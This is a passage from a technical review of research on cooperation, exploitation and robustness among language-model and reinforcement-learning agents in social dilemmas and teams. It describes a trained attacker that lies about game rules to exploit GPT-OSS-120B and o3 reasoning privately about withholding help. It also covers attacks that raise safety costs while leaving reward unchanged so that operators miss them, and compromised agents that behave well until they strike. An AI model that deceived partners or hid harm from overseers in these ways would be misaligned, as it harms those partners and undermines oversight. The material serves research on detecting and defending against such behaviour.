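Current models told to pursue their own score nearly always defect in a single round. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six models with this instruction in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, in which each player can contribute to a pool that benefits everyone. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-30B defected almost without exception. Only GPT-4o, a model from 2024, cooperated about half the time, though it did so only about a fifth of the time in the public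 goods game. Defection earns the most points in a single round, so the result mainly shows that the models understood the game and followed the instruction.

When the same players kept meeting, with an 80% chance of another round each time, the models achieved on average 59% of the payoff gain from moving from mutual defection to full cooperation, compared with 7% in a single round. Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population of models in which users keep switching to whichever model earns more. The figure rose to 99% in the repeated games but fell to 2% in the single-round games, where the more cooperative GPT-4o disappeared from the population.

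Models differ far more when the prompt contains only the rules, the history of play and a request for a choice. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) used such prompts with 25 models and 38 games, most of which lasted ten rounds. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. They also changed a great deal between generations. Among OpenAI's smallest models, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. A company that upgrades its negotiating agent may therefore get one that cooperates much more or less often.

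These averages are hard to compare because the nine frontier models played only against fixed strategies, while the other sixteen also played one another. A model that reciprocates will cooperate more if its partners do. How each model responded to its partner's last move is more informative.

| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
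| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 plays close to tit-for-tat, while Llama 3.3 70B gives its partner a slight reason to defect. The models also differ in the last round, when nobody can retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time, whereas Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in most games up to the ninth round and never in the tenth. Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may not have reasoned backward from the end of the game. Either way, a partner that defects in the last round can exploit them.

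Other recent measurements also show models responding to their partners. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated on average 91.2% of the time with generous counterparts and 17.7% with extortionate ones. Llama 3.3 70B rarely cooperated in Affonso's games, but in *The Memory Curse* (2026) it cooperated 100% of the time in a prisoner's dilemma without explicit reasoning, however many past rounds it could see. A cooperation rate therefore describes a model together with a particular prompt and set of partners.

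### Whether reasoning reduces cooperation

Several studies from 2025 suggested that reasoning makes language models less cooperative. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o played a single round of a public goods game in groups of four. It cooperated much less when it had to reason step by step before choosing, and it also cooperated less when asked to reconsider its choice.

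*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones in a 15-round game. Each of seven agents received 20 tokens per round and decided how many to put into a pool, which grew by 60% before the members shared it equally. Agents could also join an institution whose members paid to reward or punish one another. On average, GPT-4o contributed 13.7 tokens and Llama 3.3 70B 18.7, but the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview contributed only 5.4 and 9.2.

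For a third reasoning model, o3-mini, however, more reasoning went with higher contributions but a worse result for the group. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the low reasoning setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, while its earnings fell from 43.7 tokens per round to 41.5 and then 37.0. At the high setting, it earned less than the 40 tokens each agent would get if nobody contributed. Punishment probably lowered the earnings. It takes 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the target, and o3-mini used it more, relative to rewards, at the higher settings.

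A model's developer seems to affect how much it cooperates more than reasoning does. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) examined tasks in which an agent loses nothing by helping another. OpenAI's o3 reasoned explicitly about withholding help in 39.3% of its private notes, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. Affonso likewise found that a model's developer predicts cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability. Tewolde and colleagues saw Gemini 3 Flash defect in single-round games whether its reasoning was on or off. Reasoning probably helps a model find the strategy that its instructions and the game reward. That strategy is defection in a single-round game and often reciprocity in a repeated one.

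### Rewarding a model for its own payoff

The simplest way to train a model for these games is to use its own score as the reward. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with four to eight billion parameters this way. Each model played a copy of itself. As in ShapeLLM, they used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Their learning rule, a version of the policy gradient called GRPO, compared each game's outcome with those of other games that started from the same random draws.

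The models played three games of ten rounds each. One was the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used in this report, but with the moves renamed A and B to make the models less likely to recognise it. In another, Split No-Comm, two players divide three kinds of items without speaking. Each item is worth either 1 or 10 to each player, and both players know all of these values.

The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation and private information. Two players divide ten coins. Each privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other at 1. Each player sends one message, then requests some number of coins. If the requests total more than ten, the players share the coins in proportion to their requests. Both hands and both requests become public after the round, so each player can tell whether the other lied.

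The players earn the most combined points if they tell the truth and give every coin to the player with the winning hand. That yields 100 points per round, or 50 each on average, since both win equally often. If both always ask for everything, each gets five coins, and the combined payoff is 50 + 5 = 55 points, or 27.5 each on average.

All the models ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, they started out cooperating some of the time and drifted toward defection, much as the simple learners did. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before falling back to it. The models trained on Trust-and-Split usually told the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins.

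Training on a model's own payoff can still produce a strong negotiator. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that learned to bargain with its own economic gains as the reward. Its gains were more than double those of much larger models, including GPT-5.4, and it remained effective against hostile counterparts it had not met in training. These results measure how much of a deal's value the model captured, but they don't show whether it could keep up a relationship in which both sides have to give something.

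### Adding the partner's payoff

Suppose the reward is instead the agent's own payoff plus w times its partner's, where w is 0 for a purely selfish agent and 1 for an agent that values both payoffs equally. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the partner cooperates, cooperating rather than defecting gives the agent 2 points less (3 instead of 5) and the partner 3 more (3 instead of 0). If the partner defects, cooperating gives the agent only 1 point less (0 instead of 1) and the partner 4 more (5 instead of 1).

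The agent therefore prefers to cooperate with a defector when w exceeds 1/4, but with a cooperator only when w exceeds 2/3. At w = 1/2 it defects against cooperators and cooperates with defectors, the opposite of what a sensible agent would do. At w = 1 it cooperates with everyone, like the simple learners that received the summed payoff. This triples the joint payoff but raises each agent's exploitability from 0 to 1, the maximum in this game.

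Repeating the game helps little, because retaliation lowers the summed reward. Against a defector, cooperating yields a total of 5 and defecting a total of 2, so the agent loses 3 points in each round it retaliates. Winning the partner back raises the total only from 5 to 6, so the agent needs three rounds of mutual cooperation to make up for each round of retaliation. If it trains only with copies that also learn to cooperate, it soon has little chance to practise retaliating.

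Piche and colleagues observed this weakness in Trust-and-Split. Models trained on the sum of both players' payoffs earned 49.9 each when they played each other, almost the maximum. Against models trained only on their own payoff, they earned 17.5 and their opponents earned 50.6. A player can guarantee itself an average of 27.5 by always asking for all ten coins, so the models trained on the summed payoff earned at least 10 points per round less than they would have with that strategy.

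### Rewarding a moral rule

A reward can also depend on how the agent behaves toward its partner. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with partners that included a tit-for-tat program. They again adjusted a small set of added weights, and they compared four rewards: the model's own payoff, the sum of both players' payoffs, a penalty for breaking a moral rule, and a mixture of that penalty and the model's own payoff. The rule was not to defect against a partner that had cooperated in the previous round.

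With the penalty alone, the agent gets the same reward whatever it does after its partner defects, so training gives it no reason to protect itself. In theory, the mixture fixes this by including the agent's own payoff. With the payoffs used here, defecting gains the agent 1 or 2 points in the current round, so a penalty of more than 2 makes cooperating the better choice after the partner has cooperated. After the partner has defected, no penalty applies and the agent's own payoff favours defecting back. An agent that maximised this reward one round at a time would therefore play tit-for-tat after the first round.

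Training on the summed reward again made the model cooperate whatever its opponent had done last, which left it open to exploitation. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), which reviews earlier work on moral training, also notes that ethical constraints can both raise cooperation and make models easier for selfish agents to exploit. The seriousness of this problem depends on the constraint, because a rule against harming cooperators still lets a model defend itself, whereas a duty to increase the total payoff often doesn't.

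Instead of using reinforcement learning, a developer can fine-tune a model on examples of the choices it should make. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) did this with GPT-4o, using a prisoner's dilemma in which the players move one after the other and answers calculated from formulas for a selfish agent and a moral one. This method requires no training partner, but the formulas include a fixed guess about how often others cooperate, and the training doesn't show the model how a partner responds to its choices.

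### Advantage Alignment for language models

Piche and colleagues wanted models to learn reciprocity through training, without an explicit rule for it. They adapted Advantage Alignment, a learning rule that makes an agent favour its partner's gains when the interaction has gone well for the agent and oppose them when it has gone badly. The method needs both players' rewards during training, but the finished model acts only on what it can observe. The model played half its training games against its current self and half against a stored earlier version.

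They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct eight times on each game, with a different random seed each time. The table gives the average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff and own payoff | 27.5 | 27.5 | 55.0 |
| Summed payoff and summed payoff | 49.9 | 49.9 | 99.8 |
| Summed payoff and own payoff | 17.5 | 50.6 | 68.1 |
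| Advantage Alignment and itself | 41.6 | 41.6 | 83.2 |
| Advantage Alignment and own payoff | 26.2 | 30.0 | 56.2 |
| Advantage Alignment and summed payoff | 44.9 | 37.1 | 82.0 |

Advantage Alignment recovered about 63% of the joint gain lost under greedy play, and against a greedy opponent it scored only 1.3 points below the safe 27.5. Two of the eight runs failed and ended in greedy play, lowering the average. If those two earned 27.5, the other six averaged about 46. The successful runs therefore gave up little cooperation to protect against exploitation, but a developer would have to test each trained model to know whether its training had succeeded.

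The other two games gave similar results. In Split No-Comm, a pair of Advantage Alignment agents earned 219.6 together, compared with 165 for two greedy players. In the prisoner's dilemma, the pair cooperated almost fully and earned about 5.9 out of 6 together. Against a player that always defected, the agents lost mainly in the first round, when they cooperated. They took some advantage of partners that always cooperated, earning 134 to their partner's 102.7 in Split No-Comm.

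Reciprocity also depended on details of the training. Agents trained without the stored earlier versions fell back to greedy play in Split No-Comm, and those trained without the comparison between games that shared the same random draws learned almost nothing in Trust-and-Split. When Piche and colleagues made the alignment term too strong, agents could raise it by making moves that were bad for themselves, because the product of two negative advantages is positive. Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the splitting games.

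### Training a new opponent against the finished agent

Fixed opponents test an agent only against behaviour that the experimenter has thought of. A stricter test is to freeze the finished agent and train a new opponent whose only reward is its own score against that agent. The opponent can search for weaknesses that nobody anticipated. The test also shows what other agents would learn from dealing with the finished agent, which matters because their owners will presumably adjust them toward whatever gets the best results.

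Piche and colleagues first applied the test to GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, set to a low level of reasoning. The attacker, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, began to earn more at the larger model's expense after about 50 training steps in Trust-and-Split, and the gap kept widening. One of its tactics was to misstate the rules. When it held scissors and the other player held rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock, so the coins were worth more to it and the other player should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims and used its reasoning for arithmetic.

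An opponent that simply asked for every coin would not have exposed this weakness. Finding it also took little computing time or money. A similar attack on GPT-5 Nano, which the researchers ran only once, took about 56 hours on a single graphics processor and cost $300 in access fees.

Against the frozen Advantage Alignment agents, the same kind of attacker learned to cooperate in tests averaged over eight seeds. These agents retaliated against greedy play, so cooperation was the most profitable behaviour the attacker could find. This is better evidence of robustness than the small loss to a greedy opponent shown in the table, because here the attacker could try any message or request available to it.

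A different search for an attack might still succeed, as one did against LOLA. These attackers used a single training method and a small model. An attacker that started with examples of deception, or used a larger model, might discover lies that ordinary trial and error misses. A greedy agent from one of the two failed runs could also pass this test, so evaluators have to report both the result of the attack and how well the agent cooperates.

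### Transfer to new games, wordings and partners

Piche and colleagues trained and tested their agents on the same game, so their results show robustness to new partners but don't test robustness to new situations. When they applied the Trust-and-Split settings for Qwen to another base model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down after roughly 400 steps, and the model began to produce malformed output. They had not tuned the settings for Olmo, so tuning may fix the failure. They also found that a model's behaviour could depend on the format it had to use to state its move.

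Tennant and colleagues tested transfer by giving models trained on the prisoner's dilemma four other two-move games. Some of the moral strategies carried over, but swapping the labels of the moves changed the models' behaviour, which suggests that they had partly learned to prefer a particular word. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test games resemble the training game too closely to establish that the models generalise. A model that always cooperates also behaves the same way in every game of this kind, so its strategy can appear to transfer even if it has understood nothing about the new game.

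The Concordia contest at NeurIPS 2024 was a much broader test. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on 25 teams whose agents had to get along in simulated social situations. Merchants haggled over fruit, workers decided whether to strike, friends chose a pub, two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders, and reality show contestants played small dilemmas after discussing them.

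Teams developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then scored them on 14 hidden ones with unfamiliar partners. In some scenarios, most of the characters were copies of the submitted agent, which tested whether they could keep cooperating when a few outsiders were present. In others, the agent was in the minority and had to adapt to the others' habits. Most partners offered a chance to cooperate, but the organisers included some that did not, so an agent could not succeed by trusting everyone.

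The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0, the worst possible result, to 1, the best. Only five did clearly better than a simple baseline designed to act rationally. Scores dropped by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents were strongest at persuasion, while the weakest were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. Retaliation in the prisoner's dilemma is a simple way of discouraging such behaviour, so reciprocity learned there may not be enough when an agent has to argue, organise others or win over a group.

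Several teams reported that their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios. Smith and colleagues suggest that the teams may have fitted their agents to those scenarios, in which case language models could do better than the low average. The contest also didn't test training in the sense used so far, because every team used the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and could change only the surrounding program that handled its memory, calculations and prompts. Current models are far more capable, but neither Tennant and colleagues nor Piche and colleagues tested their trained models in a comparable range of hidden situations.

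## Learning to work with unknown or compromised teammates

Unlike negotiating agents, whose interests can conflict, teammates share a goal. They are usually trained through self-play, with the group's result as every agent's reward. The resulting teams can be excellent, but their skill depends on partners behaving as they did in training. A new partner hasn't learned the team's habits, and an attacker who takes over one member can exploit those habits to harm the rest.

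### Private conventions

Much of the research on unfamiliar partners uses Hanabi, a card game in which the players build five stacks of cards together, for a maximum score of 25. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own and has to rely on hints. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example that self-play agents can learn to use the hint "blue" to mean that the partner should play the first card from the left. Agents that share this convention do well together, but an unfamiliar partner will take the hint as information about colour.

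Zero-shot coordination is the problem of training agents to work with new partners without practising together first. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020), an early paper on the problem, illustrates it with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine and score 1 point in training. Two agents that trained separately will probably have settled on different levers, and if each is equally likely to have picked any of the nine, they score 1/9 on average. They would score 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, which each can identify because it is the only one with a different reward.

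Hu and colleagues turned this reasoning into a training objective. Let J(π1, π2) be the expected reward when one player follows policy π1 and the other follows π2. Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest J. Other-Play instead maximises the average of

J(π1, φ(π2))

over every relabelling φ that leaves the game unchanged. In the lever game, these are the ways of shuffling the nine equal levers. A policy of choosing one particular 1-point lever now earns only 1/9, because the shuffling turns the partner's choice into any of the nine, while the 0.9 lever stays where it is and earns 0.9. In larger games, the training algorithm draws a new random relabelling for each agent in every episode. An arbitrary signal then has no stable meaning, so the agents gain nothing by learning it.

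Other-Play agents earned 0.9 in the lever game both in training and with strangers, 0.1 less than a team that had agreed on a lever would have earned. In Hanabi, they scored higher than self-play agents when paired with independently trained partners, and preliminary tests with human players suggested the same. Hu and colleagues prove that no other training method does better if both designers use it and the game's labels carry no shared meaning. The designers therefore still have to agree on the method.

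Other-Play methods also require knowledge of the game's symmetries, which are computationally hard to find. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) avoids this requirement by training a hierarchy of agents, each of which learns to respond to the one below it, and reports competitive results in Hanabi. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) keeps the Other-Play objective but learns the symmetries, including some that are not simple relabellings.

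### Language models as strangers

Language models might coordinate more easily, since they have all been trained on text about the same human conventions. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small games such as Cat & Dog. One player, Alice, sees whether an animal is a cat or a dog. She can switch a light on or off without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a wall so that her partner Bob sees the animal too, or quit to gain 1 point. Bob can guess the animal, which gains the pair 10 points if he is right and loses them 10 if he is wrong, or quit to gain 0.5.

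If the players have agreed on what the light means, using it earns them 10 points. If they haven't, they can remove the wall for a guaranteed 5. Suppose Bob always guesses, and q is the probability that he reads the light as Alice meant it. A wrong guess loses 10 points, so signalling earns 20q − 10 on average, which is more than 5 only if q exceeds 0.75.

Pairs of different models scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its reasoning that neither meaning was more natural, but switched the light on for a cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that the natural meaning was a dog. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the right strategy, which is to remove the wall as Alice and to quit as Bob if a signal comes. Newer models are not consistently better. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when set to reason more, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much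 less often than GPT-5.2.

Telling the models that they were playing with an identical copy made things worse. With this instruction, GPT-5.2 removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. It switched the light on no matter which animal it saw, so the signal carried no information. The model acted as if it had a settled idea of the natural convention, but it did not.

Hayler and colleagues improved the results by giving every model the same written principles of coordination, but no strategy for the particular game. In Cat & Dog, the models then consistently removed the wall and collected 5. Like Other-Play, this approach works only if all the developers adopt the same method in advance. It also assumes that the partner wants to coordinate.

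### How one member can undo a team

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) is the standard demonstration that trained agents can be fragile against an attacker. The researchers studied two-player contests between simulated robots, such as a penalty shootout. The victims had trained by self-play for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. The researchers then trained a new opponent against a frozen victim, as Piche and colleagues did later. Because a frozen victim is part of the opponent's environment, ordinary reinforcement learning can search for its weaknesses. The resulting opponent's strategy is called an adversarial policy.

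The method also works against cooperative teams. The attacker controls one member, and its reward is the negative of the team's. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) applies it in the strategy game StarCraft II, where a team of four units fought three enemies. Against teams trained with two older methods, the attacker moved its unit away from the battle and two teammates followed, which left the last one to face all three enemies. The game did not allow the attacker to shoot its teammates, so it did the damage only through their habit of moving together.

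Later attacks are designed to exploit such habits. Adversarial minority influence trains an attacker-controlled agent to provoke harmful responses from its teammates. Wolfpack (2025) attacks one agent and then the teammates that come to its aid.

Training a team to respect safety limits doesn't necessarily protect it from attacks on its members. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) attacked teams trained to maximize reward while keeping a safety cost, which measures how far they break their safety limits, below a threshold. Their attacker slightly alters some members' sensor readings. It first looks for the actions by those members that would most raise the predicted safety cost, even after the honest members adjust to lower it. It then calculates small changes to the readings that lead the compromised members to choose roughly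 those actions. The table shows results for a simulated manipulation task with six agents, three of them compromised.

| Training method | Reward, no attack | Reward, attack | Safety cost, no attack | Safety cost, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 526.3 | 537.6 | 66.1 | 129.8 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 618.7 | 626.6 | 0.0 | 21.4 |
| WCMASAC | 632.9 | 634.9 | 7.2 | 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lag | 542.7 | 552.4 | 26.9 | 46.8 |

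The reward did not fall in any of the four cases, so an operator who watched only the reward would not have noticed the attack. Random noise in the same readings raised MACPO's safety cost almost as much, to 128.8, but it also lowered the reward to 497.4. Against MACPO, the designed attack's main advantage over noise is that it is harder to notice. Against MAPPO-Lag, noise did not raise the safety cost.

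Zhu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the damage. The limit's main term grows with the square of the number of compromised agents, but the measured damage grew more slowly. With MACPO, one compromised agent added 40.4 to the safety cost and three added 63.7 in total, so most of the harm came from the first. The attacker in these tests knew the agents' policies and the full state of the environment, which a real attacker often would not.

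### When relying on a partner pays

How wary an agent should be depends on how likely its partner is to be compromised and on what is at stake. Suppose joint action pays the agent 10 with an honest partner and −10 with a compromised one, while acting alone pays 4. If c is the probability that the partner is compromised, joint action pays on average

10(1 − c) − 10c = 10 − 20c,

which is more than 4 as long as c is below 0.3. The threshold depends on the stakes. Relying on an honest partner gains the agent 6 compared with acting alone, and relying on a compromised one loses it 14, so the threshold is 6/(6 + 14). If betrayal cost −50 instead of −10, the threshold would fall to 0.1.

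An agent trained for the worst case compares −10 for joint action with 4 for acting alone, so it always acts alone, however small c is. It gives up 6 whenever its partner is honest. If one partner in a hundred is compromised, joint action averages 9.8 per round, 5.8 more than the agent gets by acting alone.

An agent that cannot tell its partners apart has to treat them all alike. When c is 0.2, its best option is to rely on everyone, which earns 6 on average. An agent that knew which partners were compromised would earn 8.8, because it could act jointly with the honest ones and alone otherwise.

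### Training for the worst case

Worst-case training looks for the team policy π that does best against the most damaging attacker policy α:

maximise over π the minimum over α of J(π, α),

where J is now the team's reward. In practice, training alternates between the two sides. The algorithm first holds the team fixed and trains an attacker to lower its reward, then holds the attacker fixed and trains the team against it, and repeats.

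M3DDPG, a method from 2019, uses an approximation that takes less computation. Each agent learns as if all the others had shifted their actions slightly in the direction that hurts it most. A larger shift prepares the agent for more harmful behavior. Li and colleagues found that training in fully cooperative tasks did not converge with large shifts, so they used the largest shift that still allowed full cooperation. At that setting, the team lost little performance when no agent was compromised, but it also gained little protection, since M3DDPG was one of the two methods whose agents followed the attacker out of the StarCraft battle.

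M3DDPG treats every other agent as a possible attacker, so in theory it tolerates any number of them. But real attackers rarely control every agent. A milder approach is to include an attacker in only some training episodes and train one policy across all episodes. Li and colleagues tested a version where half the episodes had no attacker and the other half had one, chosen at random from the team.

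The choice of one half can determine what the agent learns. In a team of two, a given agent is honest in three quarters of all episodes, and in a quarter of all episodes it is honest and its partner is compromised. The probability that an honest agent's partner is compromised is therefore 1/3. In the example above, this is just over the threshold, so an agent trained on this mixture with no way to tell partners apart would always act alone, even if attacks were very rare in use.

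In StarCraft, the agents trained this way learned some useful tactics, such as retreating to make the enemy chase them. But they split their fire between two enemies instead of finishing off one at a time. When the attacker's unit advanced, two damaged teammates retreated as if help were coming, and the enemy destroyed a third, weaker one.

### Updating beliefs about each teammate

Li and colleagues' main proposed remedy lets an agent treat teammates differently according to how they behave. Each agent has a hidden type, honest or compromised, which stays the same throughout an episode. An agent starts with a prior belief about its teammates' types and revises it as it watches them.

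Suppose c is 0.2 in the earlier example, and the agent can watch its partner do a small task first. An honest partner does the task correctly 90% of the time, a compromised one 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a partner is compromised after it has done the task correctly is

0.2 × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.08,

and after a mistake it is about 0.64. The agent therefore relies on partners that succeed and acts alone with those that fail. It earns 7.48 on average, compared with 6 for relying on everyone and 4 for always acting alone. With honest partners, it gives up only 0.6 on average, because it wrongly rejects one in ten. But it is not safe in the worst case. With compromised partners it averages −0.2, whereas always acting alone would still earn it 4.

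In the method of Li and colleagues, the team's policy maximises

[sum over types θ of p(θ | H) × the minimum over attackers of Vθ],

where H is what the agent has observed so far, p(θ | H) is its current belief about who is compromised, and Vθ is the team's expected reward if that belief is correct. The milder training described above uses the prior p(θ) throughout. Here, the belief and the resulting action can change from one step to the next.

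Training uses the same mixture of episodes. Computing an agent's belief about who is compromised with Bayes' rule would require its teammates' policies, which aren't available to it after training, so a small neural network estimates the belief from the agent's observations. During training, the algorithm has access to which agents are compromised and uses this to correct the network. It also updates the attacker's policy to lower the team's reward and the honest agents' policies to raise it. It updates the attacker five to ten times as often as the honest agents, depending on the task, so that the honest agents learn to resist an attacker that has already adapted to them.

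To test the finished team, Li and colleagues froze it and trained a new attacker against each member in turn. They used three tasks, always with one compromised agent.

| Task | Team | Best possible reward under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Matching or differing moves, depending on the state | 2 agents | 50 |
| Collecting food that needs several agents | 4 agents | 1.0 |
| StarCraft II, against three enemies | 4 agents | 20 |

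The belief-based team came close to the maximum in each task and did about as well as a team whose members were told who was compromised. In StarCraft, its members concentrated their fire, and healthy units moved forward to shield damaged ones. Averaged over several kinds of attack, including random behaviour and false observations, the method beat the alternatives by about 6% in the first two tasks and 25% in StarCraft.

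When no agent was compromised, the team performed about as well as one trained with MAPPO, a standard method for cooperative teams. This is the strongest evidence that agents can become more robust without losing much teamwork. However, the result partly reflects selection, because Li and colleagues saved the versions of the agents that became more robust without losing cooperative reward. They describe handling several simultaneous attackers as a straightforward extension, but their experiments don't test it.

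The theoretical guarantee is also weaker than the results suggest. Li and colleagues prove that their policy does at least as well as one based on a fixed prior, but only in the limit of infinite time, when the beliefs have converged to the truth. An attacker can delay this convergence by behaving well. In the example, a compromised partner that does the small task correctly 90% of the time looks exactly like an honest one. The agent's belief stays at 0.2, so it relies on the partner and gets −10.

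An attacker that waits to strike also has to help the team until then. Each round of joint action gains the agent 6 over acting alone, so three honest rounds gain it more than one betrayal loses. These gains matter little in tasks where a single betrayal does irreparable harm. Evidence from earlier encounters, which reputation systems collect, can make the prior more accurate, but it is also vulnerable to an attacker that cooperates until it strikes.

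### Voting on subsets of messages

When an attacker corrupts teammates' messages, an agent can compare the messages with one another without deciding who sent the false ones. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea for a certified defence, one with a mathematical guarantee that holds whatever the attacker writes. The guarantee applies when each of N agents receives N − 1 messages at every step and the attacker can change fewer than half of them.

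The agent trains without an attacker. At each step, it sees its own observations and a random subset of k messages, and learns to act on those. In use, it applies the same policy to every subset of k messages, which gives it one proposed action per subset. It then takes the median of the proposals if actions are quantities, such as speeds, or the most common proposal if it has to pick from a list.

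The median is safe if more than half of the subsets contain no corrupted message. It then lies between the lowest and highest proposals from these clean subsets, however extreme the other proposals are. For example, if the clean proposals are 40 or 50 miles per hour, the agent will drive at a speed in that range. The table shows the trade-off for a team of ten, in which each agent receives nine messages.

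| Messages per subset | Number of subsets | Corrupted messages tolerated | Clean subsets in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 36 | 2 | 21 |
| 3 | 84 | 1 | 56 |
| 4 | 126 | 1 | 70 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Smaller subsets tolerate more corruption but give the agent less information for each proposal. This is the drawback of the defence when nobody is compromised, and in the experiments the reward without an attack rose with the subset size k. The condition is stricter for votes. The winning action must receive more votes than there are subsets containing a corrupted message. Whether it does depends on how well the honest messages agree, and the agent can check the condition at every step.

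Sun and colleagues tested the defence on a team of nine agents that searched for food and told one another where it was, and on a team of ten distributors that shared what their customers had ordered. With subsets of two messages, the guarantee covers two corrupted messages in both tasks. The attacker used reinforcement learning to learn how to mislead one chosen victim. With one or two corrupted messages, the defended victim did about as well as it did without an attack, while undefended agents sometimes did worse than agents that received no messages. With three corrupted messages, more than the guarantee covers, the defended victim still did better than the undefended one.

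Adversarial training, in which the agent trained in turn with two learned attackers, worked no better than having no defence. Training against attackers therefore doesn't guarantee robustness, even to attackers of the same kind. Sun and colleagues suggest that the agent could not adapt because the corrupted messages could come from any teammate and differ from the true ones by any amount.

The defence assumes that honest messages overlap enough for a few of them to be sufficient to choose a good action. But sometimes only one teammate has seen the danger. With nine messages and subsets of two, its warning appears in only 8 of the 36 subsets, and the other 28 can outvote it. The method treats a true message from a single teammate just as it would a false one. It also protects only against false messages, not against harmful actions by a compromised teammate.

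### Attackers that stay hidden while the team learns

The remedies so far assume that the developer controls training and can either tell the algorithm which agents are compromised or exclude attackers altogether. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, ask what a team can learn if the attacker is already inside it. A "Byzantine" member may fail in any way while seeming to work normally. A language-model agent could become Byzantine through a prompt injection.

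In one model, a central planner chooses an action for every agent. An unknown group of compromised agents sees the plan and can replace its own part of it. The planner sees only its plan, the reward and the resulting state, not what each agent did. It tries to find a plan that does well against the worst replacement the group could make.

Sun and Wang prove that this feedback alone cannot show that a plan is secure. In a small example, a planner chooses move A or B for the first of two agents, and the second agent is compromised. If the second agent behaves well, either move earns 1. If it attacks, one move still earns 1 and the other earns 0, but the planner doesn't know which. As long as the second agent behaves well, every round earns 1, so the planner can't learn which move is vulnerable. Whatever the planner does, in at least one version of the game it chooses the vulnerable move at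 least half the time on average.

Their learning algorithm therefore has a guarantee with two parts. The first is a statistical loss that grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so its average per episode shrinks toward zero. The second, the response gap, is the difference between what the attacker actually did and the worst it could have done. This gap disappears if the attacker always does as much harm as it can, but no algorithm can remove it if the attacker holds back. The guarantee holds for any number of compromised agents, as long as the same agents stay compromised, even though the algorithm never identifies them. If nobody is compromised, the team's average reward approaches the best possible, but the planner cannot distinguish this case from one in which the attackers are waiting.

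This result is theoretical, with no experiments. According to the constants in the proof, the guarantee isn't useful until after about five million episodes, even for a one-step task with two agents and two moves each. The algorithm also has to solve a difficult planning problem in every episode, and Sun and Wang don't show that a computer can solve it efficiently.

### Finding failures before deployment

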